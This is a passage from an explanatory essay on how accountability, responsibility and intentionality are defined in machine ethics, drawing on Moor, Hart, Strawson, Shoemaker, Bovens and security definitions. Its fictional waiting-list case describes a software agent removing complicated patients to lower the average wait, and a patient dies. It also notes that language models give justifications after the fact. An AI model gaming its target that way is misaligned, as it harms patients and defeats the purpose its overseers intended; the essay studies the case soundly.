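# Accountability, responsibility and intentionality in machine ethics: what the terms mean and why they resist short definitions

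## What is machine ethics, and why does it need these three words?

Machine ethics studies how people could design machines that act ethically, and what that would require. The machines can be robots or software. The field draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and some writers call it artificial morality, computational ethics or robot ethics. Many of its arguments depend on the words "accountability", "responsibility" and "intentionality", which philosophers and computer scientists do not always use to mean the same things.

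Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, said the field aims to ensure that machines behave acceptably toward human users, and perhaps toward other machines. Computer ethics, by contrast, is about what people do with computers. An employee who looks up a neighbour's medical file raises a question of computer ethics, but if a program chooses which patient a surgeon sees first, the question is one of machine ethics because it concerns what the machine does. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) made this distinction in *Why Machine Ethics?*. Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, made the same distinction by calling AI systems objects of ethics when people make and use them as tools, and subjects when the ethics is for the systems themselves.

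People can describe the same event as something a company does with its software or as something the software does. One example is a search engine, mentioned by Allen and colleagues, that collects legally private data without the knowledge of the person who typed the query. The description people choose affects where they look for the fault.

Allen and colleagues had a practical reason for focusing on the machine itself. Hundreds of engineers, often in different companies, contribute to a complex system, and perhaps none of them can predict how the finished product will respond to new inputs. The engineers' good intentions therefore guarantee little. Allen and colleagues wanted systems that could assess for themselves whether an option was ethically acceptable, but they did not infer that such systems would deserve blame. They wrote that a system that causes harm in ignorance may be no more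 blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, although its designers may be at fault. Their point was that a machine can hurt people even when it is not to blame. They put off the question of whether a machine could be genuinely ethical and asked only how to make one act as if it were. The three disagreed about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but agreed that the engineering could go ahead either way.

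*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys attempts to build ethical machines and identifies another motive in the literature: trying to program an ethical theory may help people understand it better.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the first publications in machine ethics appeared in the early 2000s, and the wider ethics of AI probably still lacks a settled scope, method or canon. The entry treats technical AI safety, which some people call alignment, as closely related to AI ethics but distinct from it. On this account, working out how to prevent a bad outcome is a technical task, and a problem belongs to ethics only when it is unclear what the right thing to do would be.

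### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who in 2006 distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. An agent is something that acts; philosophers dispute whether acting requires mental states. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor's 2009 restatement, begins with the weakest kind, the ethical-impact agent, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Because this kind of agent is defined by the consequences of its actions, a machine can go from good to bad without changing. Moor imagined a program that compares dates but stores only the last two digits of each year. It does useful work until 1999 and harmful work afterwards, when it treats dates in the new century as earlier than those in the old one.

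An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. One of Moor's examples is the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, checks that the customer has the funds and often limits daily withdrawals. The machine carries out its designers' precautions against theft automatically, without any concept of theft. Moor called this a built-in virtue. His example of the opposite is a home computer that a virus has configured to send spam.

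An explicit ethical agent can pick out the ethically relevant information in many different situations and decide what ought to be done. When principles conflict, it can work out a reasonable resolution. Moor's example was the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. The first law forbids them to injure a human being. In Moor's phrase, such a machine acts from ethics and not merely according to it, as the cash machine does.

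Full ethical agents make ethical judgements too, and can often justify them, but they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality. A normal adult human is the standard example. Moor did not define intentionality in the 2009 article or an earlier version of it, and his sentence makes sense whether the word refers to the way a thought is about something or the way a person does something on purpose.

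*Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), which gives the earlier version of the scheme, includes two qualifications that retellings often drop. A single machine can be of more than one kind, and the difference between an implicit and an explicit ethical agent may sometimes be only a matter of degree, so the four kinds are not a series of clearly separate levels.

Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents, which he thought were sophisticated enough to be interesting but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. One objection is that only full ethical agents are ethical agents at all. People confuse this claim with another, that no machine can become a full ethical agent, but Moor separated the two in his 2006 article. The conclusion that no machine could ever be an ethical agent follows only from both claims together, because the first allows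 for a machine that is conscious and free, and the second allows for the lesser kinds of ethical agent.

Moor used an analogy with chess to argue that a machine might not need consciousness to make good ethical decisions. A chess program is not conscious, but it plays well because it receives the information it needs and processes it properly. The analogy is fairly persuasive about making good decisions, but it helps much less with what happens after a bad one, since nobody demands that a chess program answer for a lost game. Moor saw this difficulty and replied briefly that people could hold a robot causally responsible, meaning that they could trace the harm to it, and then repair it so that it acts better in future. This reply leaves open whether some person should also answer for the harm.

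Tolmeijer and colleagues criticized the scheme because Moor never defined a moral agent, and because one can doubt whether an autopilot is an agent of any kind. The word "agent" has since become harder to use, because software companies have adopted it. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and warned that the word means different things in computing and philosophy. In computing it describes software that uses tools to pursue goals with some autonomy, whereas in philosophy it concerns the capacity to act, which many philosophers tie to an agent's mental states.

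Newer machines have also tested Moor's scheme. In 2009 he wrote that sophisticated explicit ethical agents existed only in films and books. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a long document of principles for its model Claude, whose central aim is that Claude should be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". That is at least an attempt at an explicit ethical agent. Aijaz (2026), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, still relies on Moor's scheme. She considers only explicit ethical agents because full ones are not imminent, though she would count those as artificial moral agents too if anyone built them. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that criteria such as Moor's suit transparent systems that follow rules but fit language models badly, because these learn patterns from enormous amounts of text.

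This is a little unfair to Moor, who expressly allowed that a neural network might acquire ethical knowledge through training. Brophy's point about evidence is stronger. Moor thought the most credible way to judge a robot's ethical competence was to ask it for its justifications. A language model can supply these fluently, but Brophy points out that it often constructs the explanation after the decision, and that the explanation need not match the process that produced the answer. A good justification may therefore show only that the model can produce one, not that it acted on the principle it cites.

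### The waiting-list case

Allen and colleagues asked how people would feel if an automated medical system denied someone they loved a life-saving operation. This section uses a similar, fictional case to compare how competing definitions apply to the same facts.

A hospital uses a vendor's software agent to manage its surgical waiting list. The agent's only instruction is to cut the average wait, and it finds that it can do this by removing complicated cases from the list. Suppose the list holds ten patients, eight of whom have waited 60 days for routine operations while two complicated cases have waited 310 days each. The average is 110 days. Removing the two complicated cases lowers it to 60, although no patient has had an operation any sooner. Nobody had told the agent to remove patients or prohibited it from doing so.

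Each day a clerk approves all of the agent's changes in one batch. One batch includes the removal of a patient who needs surgery. The clerk approves it, and the patient dies without getting the operation. The log records every step, including the instruction, the agent's calculation, the removal and the clerk's approval.

The clerk's part in this has real parallels. Cheong and colleagues ask whether programmers exercise meaningful control when they approve large bundles of code written by an AI agent. Such a bundle can determine, for instance, how long a product keeps its users' data, even if nobody deliberately made that choice. For an older, medical example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the failures of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. One of its operators testified that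 she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which did not involve patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and so did not notice when the machine was about to give an overdose.

In Moor's terms, the waiting-list agent is certainly an ethical-impact agent. The daily approval is a safety measure, so one could argue that the whole arrangement, including the clerk, is a poor example of an implicit ethical agent. The agent is not an explicit ethical agent, because it has a target but no ethical principle to weigh against it. This classification could help an engineer build a better agent, but it would be of little use to the patient's family.

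The three words correspond to questions the family would ask. Accountability concerns who must explain the death: the vendor, the hospital, the clerk, or conceivably the software through its log. Responsibility concerns who may be blamed for it. Intentionality, in one of its senses, concerns whether anything was meant. Answering one question doesn't always settle the others. A complete log might explain exactly how the patient came off the list and still leave open whether anyone deserves blame. The removal looks purposeful because the agent used it to lower the average, but no one intended a death, and the agent's instruction didn't call for one.

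Ordinary usage does not separate these questions. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation with the words "a computer can never be held accountable", followed by the conclusion that a computer must never make a management decision. This could mean that no board could summon a computer and get a proper answer from it, that punishing a computer would be senseless, or that a computer never means anything by what it does. The slide works as a warning on any of these readings, so its readers never had to choose between them. An inquiry into the patient's death would have to choose, because a log that partly addresses the first worry does nothing about the other two.

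Near the beginning of their 2020 survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues, a team of ethicists and computer scientists, called accountability, responsibility and intentionality important to machine ethics, along with agency and autonomy. They declined to define these terms because they found it hard to do so concisely and still do justice to the work and disputes in both disciplines. This is puzzling because the team had expertise in both and was writing a guide to a field that relies on these concepts.

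## What do philosophers mean by "responsibility"?

Philosophers use the word "responsibility" for a person's duties, for the causing of an event, for the mental abilities that blame presupposes, and for blame itself. Many of their lists of senses go back to the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1967 told a story about a sea captain. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship and the people on it. He was rumoured to be insane, but his doctors thought he was responsible for his actions. He insisted that the winter storms were responsible for the wreck. The courts still found him responsible, and Hart added that he was morally responsible too.

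The word "responsible" keeps changing its meaning in this story, though the shifts are easy to miss. Hart separated four senses. Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position or task, such as the captain's duty to keep his passengers safe. Causal responsibility means having brought about an outcome, with or without fault, and is the only kind a storm can have. Liability responsibility means being properly open to blame, punishment or a claim for compensation. Capacity responsibility, the sense the doctors used, means having the abilities that blame presupposes, such as understanding and self-control.

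One sense can apply without the others. If the captain really had been insane, he would still have caused the wreck but might not have deserved blame for it. A sober captain who brought the ship safely home would have had the same duties but done nothing to be blamed for.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to events that involve AI and asks in which senses an AI system, an individual or an institution can be responsible. It leaves out capacity responsibility because it assumes the people involved have it, and it divides liability into legal and moral liability. In this framework, an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but it cannot have duties or be liable. No legal system treats an AI system as a person, and most philosophers do not regard it as a moral agent, meaning an agent whose actions people can judge right or wrong as its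 own. Institutions can be responsible in every sense on the list.

### How the senses depend on one another

The philosopher Nicole Vincent added two more senses to Hart's four. Virtue responsibility is the character trait people praise when they call someone a responsible person. Outcome responsibility is what people usually mean when they ask who is responsible for something bad that has happened.

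Vincent (2009), in *Responsibility*, used two children to explain the difference between responsibility as a virtue and responsibility as a capacity. Jane, who is eight, gets herself up, makes her own lunch, does her homework and looks out for her older brother. John, who is 17, skips school and leaves his bedroom in a terrible state. Jane is the responsible one in the virtue sense, but she does not yet have an adult's mental capacities, so her parent does not really blame her when she slips. John does have them, which is why his family is so annoyed with him. People can reasonably expect more of him because he is capable of more, so he can be to blame for more.

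Judgments about one kind of responsibility thus rest on judgments about another. Vincent (2010) worked out these connections for all six senses in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, and John Danaher summarized them on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2011). Capacity affects role responsibility because it helps determine which duties a person can have. It also affects causal responsibility, because a lack of capacity can make it wrong to trace an event to that person's action. Outcome responsibility requires both causal and role responsibility, because every event has many causes and a duty gives people a reason to single out one of them. Liability depends on outcome responsibility and on virtue, since a person's character helps determine how heavy a burden they should bear.

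Danaher wondered whether there were other connections. Vincent's link between virtue and liability looks the weakest of those Vincent draws, at least for compensation, because a company that owes damages normally owes the cost of the harm, however conscientious it has been.

Vincent also offered her taxonomy as the basis of a procedure for resolving disputes, and the connections between the senses suggest how it could work. Suppose two people disagree about who or what was responsible for the wreck. If they are using different senses of the word, the storm and the captain can both be responsible. If they are using the same sense, they can examine the judgments it rests on by asking whether the captain's actions caused the wreck, whether he had a duty to prevent it and whether he was capable of doing so. Some of these questions are factual, but others depend on norms, such as how much a captain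 ought to know about the weather. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Vincent found that people have to set norms for capacities, roles and liability, so the facts of the voyage alone would not settle every dispute.

### Future tasks and past conduct

Role responsibility is about what someone should do, while outcome and liability responsibility are about what someone has already done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these prospective and retrospective responsibility. "The hospital is responsible for its patients" is usually prospective, and can be true even when nothing goes wrong. "The hospital is responsible for the death" is retrospective. The two are connected because what people can blame someone for depends partly on which tasks that person had.

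Philosophers who write about moral responsibility mostly mean the retrospective kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* considers only whether a person is related to an action in the right way to be held accountable for it, and expressly sets obligations aside. This usage can cause misunderstandings with engineers, who often "assign responsibility" by giving people tasks. Putting a named person in charge of every component of a project deals with prospective responsibility, but it doesn't settle who would deserve blame if the finished system hurt someone.

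Some philosophers take a forward-looking view of blame itself, which may cause another confusion. In 1930 Moritz Schlick argued that asking who is responsible just means asking whom to punish or reward to change future behaviour. J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in 1961. Moor's suggestion that people could trace a harm to a robot and then repair the robot is also forward-looking in this way. The usual objection is that such a view could justify blaming an innocent person whenever this would do enough good.

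Newer versions try to avoid the problem by applying the test of good effects only to the general practice of blaming people, while each act of blame still depends on what the person did. David Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, argued that the problem returns at the level of the practice, since nothing in the theory rules out a practice that allows people to blame the innocent, provided its effects are good enough.

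### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers have traditionally held that a person deserves blame only if they had control over what they did and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Hart stated these conditions in terms of capacities. Lacey (2015) explained in *Responsibility without consciousness* that Hart required the capacity to understand the considerations that bear on an action and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour, an idea that goes back at least to Aristotle. A person can have both capacities in general and still lack knowledge or control on a particular occasion.

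The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. This person caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. We would probably judge them differently if they had not bothered to read a warning next to the switch. What people should have known depends on what it was their job to find out, so the knowledge condition partly depends on role responsibility.

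Control is harder to define. On one common view, people control an action if they could have done something else. Determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, seems to make this impossible. Compatibilists, who think responsibility can exist even if determinism is true, used to reply that people could have acted differently if they would have done so had they chosen to. But this can also be true of someone with an overwhelming compulsion, who would have acted differently if they had chosen to but was unable to make that choice.

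In 1969 Harry Frankfurt tried to show that responsibility does not require alternatives. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can make him do it by interfering with his thinking. Black sees that Jones is going to do it anyway, so he never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems responsible because he acted on his own. Critics have asked how Black can be sure what Jones will do. If Black can tell because Jones's decision is determined, people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If nothing determines the decision, perhaps Jones did have an alternative. Frankfurt later said his main point was the simpler one that making an action unavoidable is different from bringing it about.

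Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise. If Frankfurt was right, this argument is incomplete, because Jones was responsible for an action he could not have avoided. The missing step may be that Jones acted for reasons of his own and software has none. Porter and colleagues mention that other philosophers cite this lack of reasons.

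### Strawson and resentment

In his 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment", the British philosopher P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through the ways people ordinarily respond to one another. If you step on my foot, I will probably resent it, but I will stop resenting it if I learn that somebody pushed you, or that you are a small child or have severe delusions. Strawson noticed that none of these excuses applies to everyone all the time. He concluded that people would have no reason to give up resentment even if determinism were true.

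Strawson called resentment, gratitude and similar feelings reactive attitudes. They are responses to the quality of a person's will, meaning the goodwill, ill will or indifference that the person's behaviour shows towards others. The same injury provokes much more resentment when it comes from contempt than when it comes from clumsiness. On his account, holding people responsible is largely a matter of being prone to these feelings towards them. The alternative is to regard them as objects to manage. He thought human beings could not regard everyone that way and would lose a great deal if they tried. Repairing a robot so that it behaves better is management in this sense, so on his view Moor's reply leaves out most of what holding someone responsible involves.

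Many philosophers accept that a person is responsible for something if and only if it would be appropriate to hold them responsible for it, but they disagree about which half explains the other. On the more natural view, resentment is appropriate because the person is responsible. Shoemaker prefers the opposite view and compares being responsible to being funny. Funny things may have nothing in common except that people with a good sense of humour are amused by them. Similarly, what makes someone blameworthy may be that people with a properly working sense of anger would be angry at them.

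If Shoemaker is right, responsibility depends on how human emotions happen to work. Derk Pereboom has imagined rational beings who feel no resentment or guilt but who care about right and wrong and hold one another to account. Such beings may be possible, and they may really be holding one another responsible. If so, there is reason to doubt that responsibility requires these emotions.

### Is there more than one kind of moral responsibility?

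Strawson's work also raised the possibility that different reactions track different kinds of responsibility. Gary Watson developed this idea in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), which was partly a reply to Susan Wolf. Wolf had criticized theories that make people responsible for whatever expresses their deepest selves. She thought that on these theories, blaming a person would be like blaming a car's bent axle for the noise it makes. Watson answered that the comparison fails because a person's values are a large part of who they are.

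Watson called this face of responsibility attributability, in which an action belongs to an agent because it expresses the agent's character or values. People make judgments of this kind when they call an action cruel or cowardly. He called the other face accountability, in which others are entitled to demand something of the agent. Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* summarizes the idea by saying that a person is accountable for an action if it is fair to impose sanctions on them for it. Many philosophers think sanctions are fair only if the person had some control. Political scientists use "accountability" for a public arrangement in which officials must explain themselves to a body with power over them, but Watson's sense requires no such body and applies equally between friends.

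Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third kind of responsibility. An agent is answerable when someone can ask for its reasons and judge it by them. In one of his cases, a mother cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she considers him worthless. Her love is attributable to her because it reflects who she is, but Shoemaker thought asking her to justify it would be pointless because it does not rest on reasons. In another case, a man fears spiders although he sincerely believes that they are not dangerous. His irrationality is attributable to him, but he has no reasons for it that he could offer anyone.

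Shoemaker used two stories about a married couple, George and Martha, to separate answerability from accountability. In *Anniversary*, Martha hints every year at the present she would like, but George misses the hints and buys her carnations, her least favourite flowers. She is disappointed and eventually gives up hinting. In *Cheating*, she finds proof that George has been having several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thought that Martha holds George answerable in *Anniversary* for disappointing her hopes, but holds him accountable in *Cheating* for violating a basic demand of their marriage.

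Shoemaker later connected each kind of responsibility with a different feature of the agent. Attributability concerns character, which people respond to with admiration or disdain. Answerability concerns judgment, and the typical responses are pride and regret. Accountability concerns a person's regard for others. It requires a capacity for empathy, and the typical responses are gratitude and anger. Watson thought that nobody could be accountable for an action that was not attributable to them, but Shoemaker thinks the three kinds are completely independent. He can therefore say that people with certain disorders are responsible in some ways and not in others, which he believes explains why we often feel ambivalent about them.

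### Smith's reply

Angela Smith (2012) argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that these distinctions are unnecessary because answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In her view, people are responsible for anything that reflects their judgments about what there is reason to do, think or feel, because it makes sense to ask them to justify such things, unlike their height. Her account covers most emotions, and also many cases of forgetting or failing to notice something, since these can reveal what a person considers important.

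Smith suspected that the killer's mother does have reasons for loving him, which lie in their shared history. A woman who had given him up for adoption at birth would presumably not feel the same devotion. This gives Smith's view some support, but Shoemaker can reply that the history explains the mother's love without being her justification for it. Smith admitted that she saw no way to settle the disagreement with such examples.

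Smith's better objection to attributability is that it includes too much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what some people do, but most of us do not think they are responsible for that behaviour. We might call a man a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital, then take it back when we learn that he has a severe form of the disorder. Smith thinks we take it back because we no longer regard him as answerable. She acknowledges that her own theory faces a similar difficulty, because a person with the disorder does seem to act on judgments, though mistaken ones.

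Smith changed only one detail of *Anniversary*, which makes it a good test of her position. In her version, Martha loses patience and asks George, with obvious resentment, why he bothers when she simply doesn't like carnations. Martha now seems to be holding him accountable. But George and what he did are unchanged, so it is hard to see how her outburst could have given him a new kind of responsibility. Smith concluded that George is answerable in both of Shoemaker's stories and that having affairs is a much more serious failure than buying the wrong flowers. How severely Martha may respond is a question about the ethics of blame.

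I find this convincing about George, who has the same abilities in both stories. It is less effective against Shoemaker's later theory, in which an agent who has one capacity but lacks another can be responsible in one sense and not in another. To test that theory, we would have to change George and leave Martha as she is, perhaps by supposing that he is incapable of empathy. He could still give his reasons for the affairs, and Martha could still judge them terrible. But if her anger is partly a demand that he appreciate what he has done to her, he may be unable to meet it.

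### Why the theories are so hard to compare

In 2016 Shoemaker and three colleagues discussed compiling a book that would present the main theories of responsibility side by side, as an earlier book had done for free will. They gave up, partly because there was no agreed way to group the theories. In his 2020 article, Shoemaker listed the rival theories, lettered from (a) to (z). Some overlap heavily, and others answer different questions.

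He traced the confusion to five basic disagreements, all of which he thought began with Strawson. Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility comes from our reactions or exists independently of them, whether it looks backward or forward, and whether there is one kind or several. They also disagree about whether blame has to be deserved and which reactions count as holding someone responsible.

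Shoemaker used hurt feelings to illustrate the last of these. Suppose an acquaintance gives you a present that you have no room for, and later sees it in your rubbish. She may be hurt even though you meant no harm and were entitled to throw it away. She is reacting to something you did as an agent, rather than to a feature such as your height. If her reaction counts as a way of holding you responsible, then responsibility does not always require ill will, control or knowledge, and almost every existing theory is wrong. Philosophers who deny that it counts need a reason, and the obvious reasons assume the theories being tested.

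Rudy-Hiller replied in *It's (almost) all about desert* that most of this disagreement stems from a fundamental question, whether moral responsibility is essentially about the harm or suffering that wrongdoers deserve. He used "retributivists" for philosophers who say it is and "Strawsonians" for those who say it isn't. Retributivists have to care about free will, because it would be terrible to make people suffer for what they could not control. They also have to look backward, since nobody can deserve to suffer now for something in the future. Strawsonians are interested in how people respond to one another in ordinary relationships, so they can worry much less about free will and about looking backward.

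Rudy-Hiller thinks the two groups are studying different things, because resentment is not a mild form of punishment. People cannot simply decide to resent someone the way a judge decides on a sentence. Punishment also requires authority over the person punished, which adults do not have over one another merely as equals. He suggests dividing the field into "retribution studies" and "interpersonal studies". Strawson himself would not count as a Strawsonian under this division, because he thought that being prepared to accept an offender's suffering was part of the same range of attitudes as resentment.

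Some philosophers object that guilt and the loss of other people's goodwill are painful whatever the blamer intends, and that causing pain needs a justification. Rudy-Hiller answers that people can demand goodwill only if they show it themselves. His diagnosis explains well why a philosopher worried about prisons and one interested in marriages often seem to talk past each other. It doesn't settle the dispute between Smith and Shoemaker, since he counts both as Strawsonians, and he accepts that disagreements will continue within each camp.

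He also proposed a core definition that he thought everyone could accept: moral responsibility is about the evaluations and reactions that are appropriate to how well or badly people's conduct fits certain norms and expectations. To include every theory, the definition has to leave open which reactions count and what makes them appropriate. It also refers only to people, so it cannot settle whether a machine could be responsible.

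### Who is responsible for the patient's death?

In the waiting-list case, the software is causally responsible for the death. Porter and colleagues recommend a test from legal theory, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Here, the set includes the patient's illness, the instruction to cut the average wait, the removal from the list and the clerk's approval. Without the removal, the other conditions would not have been enough, so the removal was a cause. The same is true of the approval and the instruction, so the clerk and whoever gave the instruction are causally responsible too.

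The software also performed its task well, since the average wait fell. It therefore met its role responsibility in this thin sense. The patient's family may well feel angry with it, but on Strawson's account it would be a proper target for their anger only if the removal showed contempt or indifference towards the patient. Lacking concern is not enough to show either, because a storm also lacks concern for anyone.

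The clerk had the job of approving the changes and, presumably, the ordinary capacities of an adult. The clerk also had control, at least in the sense that they could reject the batch. It is harder to say whether the clerk should have known what was in it. Porter and colleagues say that a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with their other duties. If the batch contained hundreds of changes and the clerk had five minutes, checking them all was not achievable, and it would be unfair to blame the clerk much. Blaming the clerk would be fairer if there were only ten changes and the removal was at the top of the list.

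In Smith's view, the clerk is answerable for not checking the changes if the clerk had judged that they did not need checking. "I always approve them" is a poor answer, but it is the kind of answer she has in mind. It is less clear whether the failure is attributable to the clerk's character, because a single hurried approval might show carelessness or only that the hospital gave one person too much to do.

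The hospital was responsible for its patients before it used the software, and it kept this duty when it handed over the list. If its managers knew, or should have known, that the agent might remove patients to meet its target, they share outcome responsibility. The vendor may share it too, depending on what it knew about how its product would pursue a target. A court might order the hospital to compensate the family even if no individual there deserved blame. Porter and colleagues regard institutions as moral agents only because the people in them are, so on their view moral blame for the hospital must lead back to particular people.

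One relative could therefore say that the software is responsible, meaning that it caused the death, while another says that the clerk is, meaning that checking the list was the clerk's job. The family's lawyer could say that the hospital is responsible, meaning that it owes them compensation. All three could be right. It might also be true that nobody is responsible, in the sense that no one deserves to suffer for what happened. Some philosophers call a case like this a responsibility gap. The hospital would be wrong to change senses in the middle of an argument, for example by telling the family that the software was responsible and concluding that the hospital owed them nothing.

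## What does "accountability" mean to political scientists and to computer scientists?

Political scientists usually use "accountability" to mean a relation in which someone must explain their conduct to others who can judge it. Computer scientists often use it to mean that a system keeps records that let people trace an action to whoever performed it. A hospital could have either kind without the other. Both differ from Watson's accountability, which is a kind of moral responsibility.

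The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) repeats a history that begins in 1085, when William I made the property holders of England render a count of what they owned. Subjects then accounted to their ruler, but the word now mostly refers to authorities answering to citizens. Several languages, including French, German and Japanese, have no exact equivalent and do not clearly separate accountability from responsibility.

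### An actor and a forum

Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, wanted to know whether European Union institutions were accountable to anyone. Critics said they were not accountable enough, but the word had become so vague that this claim was hard to check. He therefore defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

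If a bridge collapses and the transport minister has to appear before a parliamentary committee, the minister is the actor and the committee is the forum. An actor can also be an organisation, and a forum can also be a court, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The forum need not employ the actor or have given the actor any power, as when a court judges someone who does not work for it.

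The minister must give the committee the facts and justify the ministry's conduct, perhaps by explaining why it put off repairs. The obligation to do this can be informal, but it must exist, so a minister who gives a press conference only when the news is good is not being held to account. The committee must then be able to question both the information and the conduct, and finally to approve or condemn what the minister did.

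The last element, consequences, is the one scholars dispute. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens disagreed because he thought the possibility of sanctions distinguished being held to account from merely providing information. He still preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions", since ombudsmen can be very effective even though they often have no power to punish. Consequences can include resigning or having to explain yourself in front of television cameras.

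Unlike Bovens, the political scientist Staffan Lindberg includes the right to punish someone for failing to give an account in his definition of accountability, but not the right to punish them for what they did, as Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) explain in *Designing Accountable Systems*. If the minister gives a full and honest account of a terrible decision, accountability in Lindberg's sense is complete, and any punishment for the decision is a separate matter. Kacianka and Pretschner note that the two definitions also differ in a way that matters to engineers, because Bovens expects the actor to inform the forum regularly, while Lindberg lets the forum demand an account at any time. A system built to Bovens's definition would have to send out reports, whereas one built to Lindberg's could just keep its records ready.

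Under Bovens's definition, accountability is distinct from transparency, control and public consultation. A ministry can publish all its documents without anyone in particular examining or asking about them. Orders and financial incentives can control people's behaviour without requiring them to explain it. Public consultation is different because it happens before a decision, not after it.

An actor often answers to several forums. A hospital may have to answer to a minister, a court, an auditor, a medical disciplinary tribunal and a patients' association, and each applies its own standards. Bovens called this the problem of many eyes. He was unsure whether groups of citizens and clients were full forums, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences.

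### Why the concept keeps expanding

Many people use "accountable" as a compliment, meaning that someone is open, fair and responsive. In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens called this accountability as a virtue and contrasted it with accountability as a mechanism, the relation in which a forum can make an actor explain themselves. A conscientious official can have the virtue even if nobody can question them, and a dishonest official who faces a committee every month is subject to the mechanism without having the virtue.

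Bovens found that American writing more often treated accountability as a virtue, while British, Australian, Canadian and continental European work more often treated it as a mechanism. He cited a count of bills proposed in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, 50 to 70 bills had "accountability" in the title, but most hardly used the word again, let alone defined it. He doubted that anyone could write a single definition of accountability as a virtue, because the standards vary with the job. In most European parliamentary systems, people expect politicians to respond to the media but expect civil servants to be loyal to their ministers and stay out of public view.

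The mechanism is easier to identify, but more of it is not always better. Bovens quotes scholars who describe an accountability trap, in which officials under frequent scrutiny get better at satisfying their forums without getting better at their jobs.

Richard Mulgan had complained about the spread of the word ten years earlier. In *'Accountability'* (2000), he took its core sense to be calling someone to account for their actions, and listed four ways people had stretched the word. They applied it to officials' own inner standards, to institutions that control officials by other means, to anything that makes officials responsive to the public, and to democratic discussion among citizens in which nobody has to account for anything. He admitted that each extension was easy to understand, because each is closely related to calling people to account, but he worried that they could make external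 scrutiny seem less important. Lindberg later similarly complained that the word's popularity had diluted its content.

### Tracing actions in computer systems

Computer security uses the word in yet another sense. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects definitions from its own and other government publications. In several of them, accountability is a property that ensures that the actions of an entity can be traced uniquely to that entity. The entity can be a person or a piece of software. If three clerks share one password, the system lacks accountability in this sense, because its records cannot show which of them changed a file. Giving each clerk a separate login would fix this.

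These definitions list several purposes for tracing, including deterrence, finding faults, legal action and non-repudiation, which means that people cannot credibly deny what they did. Some of these purposes involve a court or an employer, but a system would still have the property if nobody ever opened the records. Another entry in the same glossary is closer to Bovens: people entrusted with secret equipment are answerable to proper authority for its loss or misuse. NIST warns readers not to treat any of its entries as official or preferred definitions.

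The international software quality standard ISO 25010, as quoted by arc42, a guide for software developers, defines accountability as a capability of a product. The software that keeps the records is what is accountable, whereas for Bovens it is whoever has to explain. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a product as accountable in this sense while refusing to answer questions about it.

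Research on privacy produced a more ambitious idea. In *Information Accountability*, Weitzner, Abelson, Berners-Lee and colleagues (2008) argued that secrecy and access controls could no longer protect personal information, because the information was too easy to copy and combine. They wanted people to be able to see how others had used information, check whether that use followed the rules, and hold those who misused it accountable. To stop the employee in the earlier example from looking up a neighbour's medical file, a hospital could lock the file, but then a doctor might be unable to open it in an emergency. Under the accountability approach, the hospital would let staff open the file, record who did, and punish those who had no good reason.

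This approach allows for a forum, since it relies on somebody to enforce the rules. The software only has to make misuse visible. Cryptographers then tried to define exactly what a system must do to identify the guilty party.

### The judge who never blames the innocent

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, proposed a general definition of accountability for protocols, which are sets of rules for what messages each participant sends and when. They had in mind tasks such as voting, auctions and signing contracts, in which people must rely on authorities that might cheat. Their definition uses a judge, which is a procedure for examining the evidence and giving a verdict on who broke the rules.

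Imagine Vera votes in an online election. The rules require the election server to send every voter a digitally signed receipt and to put every ballot on a public list. Vera has a receipt, but her ballot isn't on the list. Only the server can produce its signature, so the judge can safely blame the server. We can write this verdict as dis(server), meaning the server was dishonest.

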